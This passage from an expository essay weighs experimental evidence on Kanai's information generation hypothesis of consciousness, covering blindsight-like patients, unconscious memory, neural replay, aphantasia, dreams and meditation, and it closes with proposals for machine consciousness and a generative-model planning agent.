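| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| The screen and her hand | 2.1 | 5.2 |

DF had difficulty with delay only when the frame of the screen was visible. The other women became more accurate when they could remember the bar's angle relative to the frame, but DF did not. Hesse and Schenk conclude that she has trouble using landmarks, and that earlier experiments on her delayed pointing and eye movements had left landmarks in view.

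Goodale and Milner's theory has other support. Patients with damage to the dorsal stream often reach for a target more accurately after a delay, as if waiting let them use the intact ventral stream. In healthy people, brief magnetic stimulation of the ventral stream affected delayed grasping but not immediate grasping. *Human fMRI Reveals That Delayed Action Re-Recruits Visual Perception* proposes, from brain scans, that the ventral stream becomes active again when a person moves after the delay. Schenk and Hesse (2017) review this evidence in *Do we have distinct systems for immediate and delayed actions?* They reply that the stimulation changed how fast the hand opened but not how wide, which is the usual measure of whether someone has used an object's size. They add that dorsal areas also stay active for many seconds during a delay, and conclude that the idea of a dorsal stream without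 memory is no longer tenable. A theory in which both streams contribute to delayed action would fit most of these results, as well as DF's posting.

If DF responded after a delay to an orientation she was not aware of, she passed the delay test that Koch proposed in 2004, which treats success after a gap as a sign of consciousness, without being conscious of the orientation. The prediction that Kanai's group attach to the weak version of the information generation hypothesis would then fail for this task. Her lack of awareness is not quite certain. She may have failed to match the angle beside the slot because doing so is also a kind of pretending, which Schenk's work suggests she does badly anyway. But in earlier tests she could not describe the orientation either.

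Kanai's group could reasonably answer that DF may have prepared the turn of her wrist straight away and kept the movement ready, since she saw the slot for 1.5 seconds and knew what she would have to do. Hesse and Schenk checked that she hadn't started to turn the card early, but she could still have had a plan she hadn't yet carried out. Keeping a motor command ready is different from producing a detailed sensory representation from a model, so on this reading her success doesn't count against the strong version of the hypothesis. But the posting task couldn't have supported the hypothesis either. Because a stored command can solve it, even failure would not have shown a need for information generation. A better test would reveal only after the delay whether she should post the card at the slot's angle or at right angles to it, so that a single prepared turn would not be enough.

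Wiese observes that whether non-reflexive behaviour requires consciousness depends largely on how one defines such behaviour. A defender could exclude DF's success by calling a prepared movement that waits for a signal a kind of reflex. But Kanai's group count responding after a delay as a leading example of non-reflexive behaviour, so they would need to say in advance which delayed responses qualify.

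### Memory for things people did not see

Psychologists have also studied delayed responses in healthy people by making the stimulus hard to see. In *Working memory without consciousness* (2011), David Soto, Teemu Mäntylä and Juha Silvanto briefly flashed a striped patch and covered it with a mask. Several seconds later, people judged whether a visible patch was turned clockwise or anticlockwise from the first patch, then rated how well they had seen the first patch. They did better than chance even when they said they had seen nothing.

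People may sometimes have caught a glimpse they did not report, and a small share of such trials would be enough to produce the effect. Suppose people get 90 per cent right when they have had a glimpse and 50 per cent when they have seen nothing. If they had a glimpse on one in eight of the trials they call unseen, they will average 55 per cent on those trials. Researchers can reduce the problem by checking separately whether people can tell trials with a stimulus from trials without one. But people may be able to do this only because unconscious information helps them guess, so the check can also reject cases of real unconscious memory.

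People may also guess at once and remember the guess. Someone who saw nothing may have a hunch that the stripes leaned left and consciously keep "left" in mind for the next five seconds. Only the perception would then be unconscious, since they would be using ordinary conscious memory to retain the guess.

Brain recordings help with this second objection. In 2016 Jean-Rémi King, Niccolo Pescetelli and Stanislas Dehaene recorded the magnetic fields of people's brains while the people briefly held a masked pattern in mind. The researchers could detect the pattern's orientation throughout the interval, even when people reported seeing nothing. In 2017 Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues used longer delays and asked people to say where on the screen a target had appeared. After several seconds people could still locate unseen targets better than chance. On trials where they had seen the target,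 the recordings contained a lasting change in brain rhythms and a detectable trace of the target's location. On unseen trials, both disappeared during the delay. If people had been consciously holding on to a guess, the change in rhythms should have lasted on those trials too.

Trübutschek and colleagues suggest that the brain had stored the location without sustained firing, through temporary changes in the strength of connections between neurons. When a neuron fires, some of its connections stay stronger for a few seconds, so a later burst of activity tends to revive the same pattern. They showed in simulations that this could support performance above chance.

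Defenders of the information generation hypothesis can reply that silent storage does not generate information. The brain has no sensory representation of the target during the delay, so the strong version of the hypothesis does not imply that anyone should be conscious of it. This reply works, but it gives consciousness a smaller role. The 2019 paper argued that people need consciousness to keep information after a stimulus has gone, and here they keep it without consciousness. The recordings by King and colleagues are a little harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because the brain was actively representing an unseen pattern that was no longer there. However, that activity might be a lingering response to the stimulus rather than the product of a model.

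The two sides should disagree more clearly about tasks in which people have to change what they remember. In a 2019 study by Trübutschek's group, people were shown a faint target and then had to report where it would be after a rotation around the centre of the screen. Remembering the target's location is not enough, because the right answer is a place where nothing appeared. People did better than chance even with unseen targets, but the brain rhythms associated with conscious memory came back at the moment of rotation. One interpretation is that people became conscious of a guessed location in order to rotate it, though they had never consciously seen the target. Kanai's group should expect this, and it is among the better evidence on their side. But it depends on treating a brain rhythm as a sign of consciousness. That inference comes from other trials and could be wrong, because the rhythm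 may only reflect the effort of rotating something.

### Planning and replay

Kanai and colleagues do not test their prediction that model-based choice requires consciousness. The most direct evidence concerns knowledge of a task's rules. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Pedro Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) had people learn a decision task by trial and error. Each choice led, with some uncertainty, to one of two states, which sometimes gave a reward. Most people began by repeating whatever choice had just led to a reward, and only a minority learned from experience to use the task's structure. When the researchers explained the structure, model-based choice increased sharply.

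The pattern resembles Lovibond's results and has the same limits. People who can state the rules are better at planning with them, which fits the prediction of Kanai's group. But some people became model-based without instruction, and it is unclear whether they could state what they had learned. An explanation also gives many people information they did not have, rather than only making them aware of a structure they had already learned, and people cannot plan with a model they lack, consciously or unconsciously.

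Brain activity during rest and sleep is a more serious problem for the strong version. As a rat explores a maze, neurons called place cells in its hippocampus fire at particular spots, so a path through the maze produces a sequence of firing. During later rest or sleep, the same sequences recur much faster, along with some that are not repeats. In a 2015 experiment by Freyja Ólafsdóttir and colleagues, which Juliani and colleagues cite as a case of preplay, rats saw food placed in a part of a maze they could not reach. While the rats rested afterwards, their place cells fired in sequences that corresponded to the path the rats later took through that part. This did not happen for a similar part of the maze without food.

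A place-cell sequence for a path the rat has never taken, towards food it wants, is close to what Kanai's group mean by planning. If it counts as information generation and can occur in dreamless sleep, the strong version is false. The best reply is that place cells represent locations in a compact code. Nothing in their firing resembles the sight or smell of the maze, so the sequence could be a plan in outline, like a route drawn on a map. But Daoyun Ji and Matthew Wilson reported in 2007 that cells in the visual cortex of sleeping rats replayed sequences together with the hippocampus, which weakens this reply. A defender would then have to say that the visual activity was too sparse to count as detailed, or that the rats were dreaming. It is hard to check whether rats are dreaming, and people woken from deep sleep report dreams only some of the time.

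Studies of human replay avoid some of this uncertainty. Yunzhe Liu, Raymond Dolan and colleagues (2019) taught people a rule for putting pictures in order, then showed them new pictures in a jumbled sequence. While the people rested, patterns of brain activity associated with each picture recurred about a twentieth of a second apart, in the order given by the rule. The people had never seen the pictures in that order, which rules out simple storage. The researchers had identified the patterns while people were looking at the pictures, so the patterns had something to do with vision. It seems unlikely that the people experienced each picture at twenty a second, but the researchers could not have asked them, because they found the sequences by analysing the recordings afterwards. A pattern that lets a computer tell a picture of a face from a picture of a house may also contain very little detail.

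Both cases depend on a measure of detail that Kanai's group have not yet provided. Until they do, they can treat any replay found to be unconscious as too sketchy to count, so only its vagueness protects the strong version from this evidence. The weak version is easier to defend because it requires consciousness only for simulations that the animal holds on to and uses in a choice. Fast replay could then train an animal's habits or consolidate its memories unconsciously. But if unconscious replay alone turned out to guide decisions, the prediction that success in such tasks always depends on consciousness would have to be dropped.

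### A more decisive experiment

A proper test of the hypothesis would need a task that people could not solve using only stored responses and lasting traces. Outcome devaluation, the laboratory version of giving the agent at the fork a large meal before it chooses again, is a good starting point. However, it is difficult to combine with a cue that people do not see.

Suppose people learn, with everything clearly visible, that each of several shapes determines what two buttons do. After a triangle, the left button brings up a picture of a key and the right button a picture of a spoon. After a circle, the pictures are swapped, and other shapes go with other pairs of pictures. In the test, a masked shape appears briefly. The screen shows the outline of a hole only afterwards, and the person wins money by choosing the button whose pictured object would fit through it. The pictures do not appear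 during the test, so nobody can learn the answers as it goes on.

The hole should appear after the shape. If it came first, a person could consciously work out a rule such as "triangle, so press left", and an unseen triangle might then trigger the prepared response. For the same reason, each combination of shape and hole should appear only once. The hole also requires people to remember visual detail, since someone who remembers only the word "key" doesn't know whether that particular key would fit. Both pictures should have earned equal rewards during training, so that stored values give no reason to prefer either button.

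The researchers would need to show that unseen shapes can have some effect, or a failure to plan with them would mean little. They could include trials on which habit is enough because one button has always been rewarded after a particular shape. A 2021 paper by Lina Skora and colleagues, *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, suggests that even this may be hard to achieve. If masked cues cannot support simple reward learning, their failure to support planning would not be evidence about simulation in particular. Masked shapes would be more likely to have an effect if participants had first learned the habits with visible ones.

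People might also fail to see the shape but consciously imagine the key. The researchers would therefore have to ask about the imagined picture as well as the shape, and look for activity specific to that picture in the visual areas of the brain. The possible results on trials with unseen shapes have different implications:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People fail even when habit is enough. | The mask was too strong, and the experiment does not test the hypothesis. |
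| Habit works, but choices that need a simulation are at chance. | The prediction that such choices require awareness gains support. |
| These choices succeed, and people report imagining the picture. | Consciousness of the shape is unnecessary, but consciousness of the simulation may still be needed. |
| These choices succeed with detailed activity for the picture, and people report no image. | The prediction fails, and so does the strong version, unless people had an image they could not report. |

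Such an experiment would have to be large. If people chose correctly on 55 per cent of unseen trials, researchers would need about 620 trials to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that they did better than guessing, using a conventional one-sided test. That would take 31 people with 20 usable trials each, and more if people differ much from one another. Many published studies of awareness and learning have been smaller.

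The researchers should use the same flash and mask on every trial, then compare trials on which people notice the faint shape with trials on which they do not. A stronger flash would make people conscious of the shape, but it would also give every later stage of processing a better signal, which might itself improve planning. Identical flashes reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the brain responds more strongly on some trials than on others. If people could solve the task only when they reported the shape, the researchers would have shown that planning needs access to the shape, but not that it needs experience, which Block distinguishes from access.

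## Whether internally generated images are always experienced

The strong version of the information generation hypothesis claims that generating a representation is enough for consciousness. If so, a brain can't produce a detailed image that the person doesn't experience. Kanai's group also treats ordinary seeing as a product of the brain's generative models, which suggests that experience requires generation. Either claim could be false while the other is true.

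### Feedback and seeing

When a picture appears, a first wave of activity passes rapidly from the eyes to many visual areas. Connections within those areas and feedback from higher ones then change what each neuron responds to (*The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, 2000). In his 2017 slides, Kanai linked the first wave to unconscious processing and the feedback to consciousness, citing recordings from monkeys and mice.

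Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema showed monkeys a square made of short lines, on a background of lines with the opposite tilt. According to *Need for cross-level iterative re-entry in models of visual processing*, neurons in the primary visual cortex responded to the tilt of the lines after about 40 milliseconds, to the edges of the square after about 80, and to the square as distinct from its background after about 120. In animals without the higher visual areas, only the third response was missing, so it seems to depend on feedback.

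Anaesthesia has a similar effect. In *Figure-ground activity in primary visual cortex is suppressed by anesthesia* (1998), Lamme's group kept the lines in each neuron's receptive field identical and varied only whether they belonged to the figure or the background. The neurons responded differently to figure and background in awake monkeys but not in anaesthetised ones, although their tuning to simple features did not change. Supèr, Spekreijse and Lamme found in *Two distinct modes of sensory processing observed in monkey primary visual cortex* (2001) that when awake monkeys missed an obvious stimulus, activity later than 100 milliseconds was suppressed. They placed this activity between purely sensory processing and the stages at which a monkey decides and moves, so it probably doesn't just reflect preparation to respond.

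These results link feedback with seeing, but they don't show that the feedback generates an image, because the lines were on the screen throughout. Predictive coding can also explain the stronger response to the figure as prediction error, since a patch of lines is harder to predict when the lines around it tilt the other way. If so, the activity that accompanies seeing is the kind of signal Kanai's group associate with unconscious encoding.

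Kanai cited a study of touch as causal evidence. In *A Top-Down Cortical Circuit for Accurate Sensory Perception*, Manita, Suzuki and colleagues (2015) studied a loop in mice between the primary touch area and a motor area called M2. A touch activated the touch area first and then M2, which sent back signals that kept neurons in the touch area firing. When the researchers used light to block these signals, the mice perceived surfaces less accurately. The Neuroscience News headline, "Using Optogenetics to Switch Off Tactile Sensation", overstates this result, because a mouse that confuses two surfaces may still feel both.

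Late activity may also have more to do with using a stimulus than with experiencing it. *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* compares mice that had learned to respond to a change in the tilt of a pattern with mice that had not. The change caused a brief response in the primary visual cortex of both groups, but only the trained mice had a second wave of activity, which began after about 200 milliseconds and occurred mainly when they responded correctly. The untrained mice could presumably see the pattern too. A weaker second wave also occurred when trained mice responded even though nothing had changed. These mice may only have decided to respond, though Kanai's group could say that they had generated a change and seen it.

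### Predictions without awareness

The feedback that helps mice perceive a texture also operates while they sleep. In *Top-down cortical input during NREM sleep consolidates perceptual memory* (2016), mice learned new textures and then slept. During the first hour of non-REM sleep, in which people often report no experience, the researchers blocked the signals from M2 to the touch area. The touch area then reactivated less, and the mice retained less of what they had learned. Feedback of this kind doesn't seem to guarantee consciousness. Defenders of the strong version could reply, as with the resting rats, that the mice were dreaming or that the reactivated pattern was too sketchy to count.

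Some apparent evidence of prediction during sleep has a simpler explanation. In 2015 Melanie Strauss, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues played groups of five sounds to people who were awake or asleep. Sometimes the fifth sound differed from the first four, and sometimes a whole group broke the pattern of earlier groups. During sleep, the brain's response to a broken group pattern disappeared. Its response to an odd fifth sound survived, but without a peak that the researchers attributed to prediction error. Adaptation can explain the remaining response, because neurons respond less and less to a repeated sound and so respond more strongly to a new one. This result favours the proposal by Kanai's group, because even quite simple predictions seem to have stopped when people fell asleep.

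A visual illusion provides a more direct test. When several black discs with wedges cut out are arranged in the right way, people see a bright shape between them that isn't there. The brain supplies the shape's surface, so the illusion is a small case of generation. Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues reported in 2017 that they had made people miss such shapes in two ways. One was masking, in which another pattern quickly follows the discs. The other was the attentional blink, in which people who have just spotted one target often miss a second that appears a fraction of a second later.

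Masking and the attentional blink both made people worse at reporting the illusory surface. Masking also weakened the trace of the surface in recordings of their brain activity, but the blink left the trace as clear as before. During the blink, their brains had apparently generated a surface they could not access. If the hypothesis is about access consciousness, as Kanai has said, this result counts against the strong version. A defender could answer that the surface was too slight to qualify as detailed, or adopt Lamme's view that people experienced it but could not report it. Workspace theorists need neither reply, since they expect the brain to generate things that it does not broadcast.

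Workspace theorists have more difficulty explaining the results of Mei and Soto (2025), who reanalysed brain scans of people looking at visible and invisible pictures in *Brain Representation in Conscious and Unconscious Vision*. Image-recognition networks could predict the brain's response to both kinds of picture, in frontal and parietal areas as well as visual ones. If unseen content reaches frontal areas, reaching them can't be enough to make it conscious, and Dehaene would have to rely on the stronger claim that it never ignites there. The finding is compatible with the proposal from Kanai's group, because the unseen pictures came in through the eyes and the brain only had to encode them.

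### People who report no mental images

About 4 per cent of people have aphantasia, according to *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation*. They cannot voluntarily form visual images, and many also lack imagery in other senses. Researchers usually identify them with a questionnaire about how vivid their images are, but *The diversity of consciousness* (Monzel, Digard and Zeman, 2026) also reviews measures of performance and of brain and bodily activity. Some of these measures support what people with aphantasia report, so they are probably not just describing ordinary images in unusual words. For example, most people's pupils shrink when they imagine something bright, and *Missing images* notes that this effect is weaker in aphantasia. Imagining a picture also has less influence on what people with aphantasia see next.

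The strong version would be false if people with aphantasia generated images unconsciously. To look for signs of this, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, scanned people with and without aphantasia, about 15 in each group, while they looked at patterns or tried to imagine them. The researchers then used a computer program to predict, from activity in the primary visual cortex, which pattern each person was trying to imagine. The program was equally accurate in both groups.

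The activity differed between the two groups, however. A program trained on scans of people looking at the patterns could also recognise what people with ordinary imagery were imagining, but not what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. The right half of the brain normally handles the left half of the visual field, but when people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern on the left, the relevant activity was in the left half of the brain.

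Joel Pearson, one of the researchers, said in UNSW's *Mind blindness decoded* (2025) that people with aphantasia seem to have images of a sort, but that these are too weak or distorted to become conscious. Scholz, Monzel and Liu, in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object that activity which does not resemble perception should not count as imagery. A program can tell two patterns apart using any consistent difference in brain activity, even one unrelated to how the patterns look. Eye movements could also produce such differences, and PsyPost lists the lack of eye-tracking among the experiment's limits. A glance to the left would move the centre of the screen into the right half of the visual field, which could produce activity on the unexpected side of the brain.

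If Scholz and colleagues are right, the result fits the strong version quite well. On their interpretation, the people who reported images had activity in a sensory format, as information generation requires, and the people who reported none did not. Pearson's interpretation is only slightly less favourable, since a weak and distorted image might not contain enough detail to be conscious. The experiment does threaten the view that any activity in the primary visual cortex that represents a pattern must come with an experience of it.

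Two other experiments also challenge the hypothesis. In *Sensory representations in primary visual cortex are not sufficient for subjective imagery*, blindfolded people listened to evocative sounds in a scanner. When people with aphantasia tried to picture what they heard, researchers could not identify the sound from activity in their primary visual cortex. The researchers could identify it when the same people simply listened, even though they reported no images. The sounds seem to have activated visual knowledge automatically, and trying to form an image somehow prevented this. Stored visual input can't explain the result, because the participants were shown no pictures. But brain activity can distinguish a dog from a car without resembling either, so the objection by Scholz and colleagues could apply here too.

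The other experiment, described in the conference abstract *Aphantasia: Not the problem of neural representation?*, included only four people, three of whom had aphantasia. They held the tilt of a striped pattern in mind for 11 seconds, and in another session they imagined a pattern at a tilt indicated by an arrow. The researchers could read the tilt from activity in the early visual cortex in every participant and in both tasks. The memory result may reflect a lingering trace of the pattern, and the imagery result may come partly from having just seen a tilted arrow.

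Researchers also disagree about the cause of aphantasia. Silvanto (2025), in *Interoception, insula, and agency*, proposes that in aphantasia, signals from inside the body are too unreliable to support strong predictions about imagined things, so the predictions barely activate the visual cortex. On this account, people with aphantasia experience no image because they generate none, as Kanai's group would expect. *Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations underlying conscious access*, which compares the brain structure of 18 people with aphantasia and 18 without, instead attributes the condition to frontotemporal and cingulate regions. This would fit a theory that an image must be broadcast or monitored to become conscious. But structural differences in these regions can't show that the visual areas contain images that fail to become conscious, because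 the same regions might be needed to start generating an image.

### Planning and remembering without pictures

People with aphantasia do well on many tasks that seem to require imagery. In 2022 Zoë Pounder and colleagues found only minimal differences between them and other people on a set of tasks that included mental rotation. In *Aphantasia reimagined*, Phillips considers four explanations for such results: people with aphantasia may report their imagery in idiosyncratic ways, misjudge their own experience, use unconscious images, or have no images and rely on other strategies. He finds none of these fully satisfying and argues that the puzzle comes from failing to distinguish imagery of objects from spatial imagery.

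In 2021 Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues asked 61 people with aphantasia and 52 with typical imagery to draw photographs of rooms from memory. The people with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but they put the objects in the right places about as accurately as the others. They seem to have remembered the layout of a room without being able to recreate its appearance.

The clearest deficits involve personal memories. According to *Missing images*, several studies found that people with aphantasia recall fewer details of events in their lives, including details of time, place and emotion that can be remembered without a picture. Their memories also tend to be less emotional, and they are less confident in them. *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* adds that aphantasia affects how people imagine future events, and that people with it respond less emotionally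 to frightening stories, though not to frightening pictures. Kanai's group could cite these findings as evidence that generating sensory detail is useful, but studies of future thinking usually measure how rich an imagined event is, not whether a person's plans succeed.

These findings present Kanai's group with a dilemma. If people with aphantasia solve imagery tasks by generating visual detail unconsciously, the strong version is false. If they solve them without generating visual detail, then such tasks don't require it and can't serve as evidence of what consciousness is for. The best response is that people with aphantasia generate something else, such as a spatial layout or words, and are conscious of that. But then a layout without sensory detail would count as a generated representation. Defenders of the strong version would lose their best reply to the experiments on resting rats,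 which was that a sequence of place cells is only an outline of a route.

A better test would require visual knowledge that a layout or a description could not replace. For example, people could learn that two buttons produce different shades of blue, too similar to have different names. Later they would see a new shade and win money by pressing the button whose colour was closer to it. If people with aphantasia did much worse than others, despite telling the two shades apart equally well when both were visible, planning with sensory detail would seem to require conscious imagery. If people with aphantasia did equally well, researchers would need to find out whether these participants' brains had generated the colour.

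### Telling imagination from perception

In a study reported in 1910, the psychologist Cheves Perky asked volunteers to imagine objects such as a banana on a screen, then secretly projected a faint picture of the same object. Most of them thought they were imagining the picture. This is hard to explain if real and imagined objects always seem unmistakably different.

In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming investigated how people judge whether they are seeing something or imagining it. They asked more than 600 people to imagine tilted lines while watching visual noise, like the static on an old television. Sometimes real lines gradually appeared without warning, with either the imagined tilt or a different one. Each person had only one critical trial, because people who have seen one real pattern soon learn to expect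 more. People were more likely to say that the lines were real when they had been imagining the same tilt.

The researchers concluded that the brain adds imagined and perceived signals together and judges the total to be real if it is strong enough. To see how this works, suppose a faint pattern adds 1 unit to the signal, imagining that pattern adds 0.5, and random noise has a standard deviation of 1. A person says that the pattern is real whenever the total exceeds 1.5. She would then say so this often:

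| What she imagines | Nothing is shown | The faint pattern is shown |
|---|---|---|
| A different pattern | 7% | 31% |
| The same pattern | 16% | 50% |

If her brain instead tracked its own contribution and subtracted it, imagining the pattern would make no difference and the two rows would be identical. Dijkstra and Fleming's results fit the first account better, which is a problem for any theory in which people recognise their images mainly by remembering that they chose to produce them.

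Dijkstra, Fleming and two colleagues scanned 26 people doing a similar task in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025). The fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the brain, was more active when people judged a pattern to be real, even on trials when there was no pattern. Activity in the anterior insula, deep in the folds of the cortex towards the front, also rose when people judged something to be real. The researchers suggest that areas outside the visual system convert the strength of the visual signal into a yes-or-no judgement.

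This result partly supports both views. The insula's role is consistent with a separate monitor, which Hakwan Lau's theory requires. But the monitor seems to rely on a property of the visual activity, which is close to the suggestion by Kanai's group that people use the amount of generated detail to tell what is real. Signal strength and detail are different, however, since a bright blur produces a strong signal with little detail and a faint engraving produces a weak signal with a lot of detail. The experiments used simple striped patterns that varied little in detail, so they can't show which property matters. Researchers could test this by asking people to imagine a sharp or a blurred pattern of the same contrast and comparing how often they mistake each for a real one.

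The experiments also provide more evidence about how people judge something to be real than about how they experience it. People who said that a pattern was imaginary had usually still imagined it, and could rate how vivid it was. Kanai and colleagues can therefore argue that generation produces the image and another process determines whether it is judged to be real.

### Dreams

Dreams provide the best evidence that a brain can produce rich experience with almost no sensory input. In 2013 Tomoyasu Horikawa and colleagues woke three volunteers about 200 times each, soon after they had fallen asleep, and asked what they had been seeing. The researchers had trained a program on brain scans of the same people looking at pictures. Using visual activity from just before each awakening, the program correctly identified which of two kinds of object had been in the dream about 60 per cent of the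 time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. This suggests that dreaming uses some of the same representations as seeing. The same kind of decoding failed when people with aphantasia tried to imagine patterns. But in a 2025 abstract, *Decoding hierarchical visual feature representations in mental imagery of aphantasics*, Horikawa wrote that it remains unclear what such shared activity contributes to awareness.

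Dreamed objects also guide the eyes more like real ones than like imagined ones. People's eyes can follow a moving target smoothly, but they move in jumps when the target is only imagined. In 2018 Stephen LaBerge and colleagues studied lucid dreamers, who know that they are dreaming and can carry out instructions they received beforehand. When they watched their dreamed thumb trace a circle, their eyes followed it smoothly. This supports the proposal that the brain generates more detailed or stronger images when there is no competing input. But REM sleep also changes the brain's chemistry, which might have the same effect.

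Lucid dreams make it unlikely that vividness comes from judging an experience to be real. A lucid dreamer who sees her thumb moving knows that the movement isn't real, yet the dream can remain vivid. A defender of the monitoring theory could reply that the relevant judgement is automatic and that her knowledge can't override it, just as people still see a visual illusion when they know it is false.

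Some people with aphantasia dream in pictures and others do not, according to Scientific American. Those who do must have a working visual generator, so their difficulty may lie in starting it deliberately. Silvanto similarly links imagery to a sense of agency, which people need to begin and control an image. Comparing the two groups on memory and planning would be useful. If the generator also helped people unconsciously while they were awake, those who dream in pictures should do better on tasks that seem to require imagery.

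If all dreams involve generation, we might also expect a sleeping brain that generates nothing to have no experience. In 2017 Francesca Siclari, Giulio Tononi and colleagues compared people's brain activity before awakenings when they reported a dream and awakenings when they did not. During dreams, slow waves were weaker in a region towards the back of the brain, in both REM and non-REM sleep. The researchers could use this difference to predict with 87 per cent accuracy whether a non-REM sleeper would report a dream. Many of the areas involved are sensory, which fits the hypothesis. The finding also fits Lamme's view and integrated information theory, but it fits less well with theories that locate consciousness in the front of the brain.

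### Experience without content

If people can be conscious of nothing in particular, information generation may not be necessary for consciousness. Wiese allows for the possibility of such states and credits the philosopher Jennifer Windt with the concept of "minimal phenomenal experience", the simplest possible kind of consciousness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes it as lacking time, a self and a point of view. It might occur on its own in dreamless sleep, or it might also underlie all other experience.

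The evidence consists largely of reports by meditators. In 2021 Alex Gamma and Metzinger published an analysis of 1,403 questionnaires from meditators who said they had experienced pure awareness. So many people are unlikely to have invented the state, but they were describing it from memory and may have learned from their traditions how to describe it. A person who can later say that she was aware, and that the awareness was peaceful or lasted a long time, seems to have noticed something about it, so the state may have had a little content.

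Sleep reports are also hard to interpret. People sometimes wake up and say that they were dreaming but can't say what about. They may have had an experience without content, or an ordinary dream whose content they forgot. A sleeper who remembers nothing may have been unconscious, or may have had a dream and forgotten it.

Brain recordings can partly compensate for this. In a 2024 preprint, *Neural correlates of pure presence*, Melanie Boly, Giulio Tononi and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of long-term meditators on retreat. The meditators described a vivid brightness without objects, thoughts or a self. During this state, they showed fewer of the slow waves typical of dreamless sleep, so they were not dozing. They also showed less fast activity, which usually accompanies active neurons, than when their minds wandered or when they watched or imagined a film.

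Integrated information theory predicts this, since it allows a nearly silent brain to be conscious as long as its neurons can still affect one another. The information generation hypothesis does not, because latent abilities produce no representation until the brain uses them. The reported vividness is also hard for Kanai's group to explain, because they attribute vivid experience to the amount of detail the brain generates, and there was almost none here. However, less fast activity on the scalp does not mean the brain was silent, and supporters of integrated information theory ran the experiment.

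A weaker form of the hypothesis would be compatible with Metzinger's own explanation. He proposes that pure awareness represents tonic alertness, the brain's general readiness to respond. A brain that models its own alertness is representing something, even if the model contains no sights or sounds. Kanai's group could say that the brain generates this representation, but they would have to drop the requirement that it be detailed or sensory in format.

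Strauss's experiment on sleepers could be adapted to test whether the brain still generates predictions during meditation. Researchers could play the same groups of sounds to experienced meditators and ask them to signal with a small finger movement as they left the meditative state. If the response that Strauss attributed to prediction error disappeared without the slow waves of sleep appearing, and the meditators reported having been aware, that would be evidence for experience with very little generation. It would not rule out predictions about breathing or posture, which the brain may never stop making.

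## Building the function into machines and inferring consciousness

Research on human consciousness depends heavily on what people report. Reports from a machine are much weaker evidence, because engineers can make any computer print the words "I am conscious". But engineers can also record the state of every unit in an artificial network and rewire it as they like, which nobody can do with a brain. Kanai hoped to take advantage of this access. If consciousness has a function, engineers can build a machine that performs it and study how the machine works.

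In Nautilus, he compares this approach with the history of the steam engine, which engineers built before physicists had worked out the laws of thermodynamics. But engineers can't observe whether a machine has experiences the way they could see whether a steam engine pumped water, so they would still need a theory to judge whether they had succeeded.

### Creating and proving

In 2017 Kanai divided the problem of machine consciousness into two tasks, building a machine with the functions of consciousness and proving that it has phenomenal experience. He expected the free energy principle, the general theory behind active inference, to guide the first task because it covers perception, action and counterfactual predictions. He expected integrated information theory (IIT) to help with the second by supplying a measure of consciousness. On one of his slides he predicted, perhaps jokingly, that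 "IIT 8.0" would dissolve the hard problem by 2030.

Kanai also used a list of four kinds of machine consciousness that David Gamez published in 2008:

| Kind | What the machine has | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 | Outward behaviour associated with consciousness | A program that talks about feelings |
| MC2 | Cognitive characteristics associated with consciousness | A robot that simulates its next move |
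| MC3 | An architecture that researchers claim is a cause or correlate of human consciousness | A network with feedback like that in the visual cortex |
| MC4 | Phenomenal experience | A machine that feels pain |

Whether a machine belongs to MC3 depends on what researchers believe about the human brain. If they stopped believing that feedback matters, the network in the table would no longer qualify, even if the network itself stayed the same.

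Kanai draws on Searle to argue that the right causal structure should produce experience. This argument concerns the step from MC3 to MC4. Searle would accept it only if the structure included whatever powers of brain tissue produce experience, and he argued in 1980 that running a program can't supply those powers, whatever the program does. Kanai went on to describe the first task as identifying the "functional aspects" of consciousness, but Searle's view gives no reason to think that copying those aspects is enough to produce experience.

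Kanai also proposed seeking more direct proof by connecting a human brain to an AI system to check whether the system has qualia. A possible precedent is the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains are connected at the thalamus and who seem to share some sensations. But if a volunteer saw a new colour whenever the connection was on, the machine's signals might only have caused an experience in her own brain. A cochlear implant lets a deaf person hear by sending signals to a nerve, and nobody concludes from this that the implant hears.

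### Agents that search imagined futures

Kanai planned to build the functions of consciousness in three steps. A machine would first learn a generative model, which would give it perception. It would then act to reduce its prediction errors, which would give it attention and a form of agency. Finally, it would use the model to simulate situations that were not happening, which would give it thought and intention.

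One prototype for the final step played cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. The agent, built at Araya, learned to predict what it would sense and do over the next 16 frames of the simulation, whereas many learning programs predict how much reward an action will bring. Each setting of the agent's latent variables represented one possible future, including its own pushes. To bring the cart to a target, the agent searched for a setting whose future ended with the cart there, then made the pushes in that future.

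The search used gradient descent, a method that repeatedly changes a value in the direction that reduces an error. Suppose there is one latent variable, *z*, and the decoder predicts that the cart will finish 2*z* metres to the right. If the target is 3 metres to the right, the error is (2*z* − 3)². Starting from *z* = 0 and moving by a tenth of the gradient each time, the agent tries 1.2, 1.44 and 1.488, and the imagined cart finishes at 2.4, 2.88 and 2.98 metres. If someone moves the target to 1 metre left of the start, the agent can search again with the same network, so it can pursue a new goal without retraining, like the model-based agent at the fork.

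*Counterfactual Control for Free from Generative Models* (2017) is probably the paper behind this agent. The planning is "free" in the sense that the agent learns only to predict, and the search then turns its predictions into a plan. But this method could fail in a world with chance events, because a latent setting describes a whole future, which can include good luck as well as good actions. If gusts of wind sometimes blew the cart to the target, the agent might choose a future in which the wind moved the cart, and then wait for a gust that never came. To plan well, it would have to separate the effects of its own actions from chance events.

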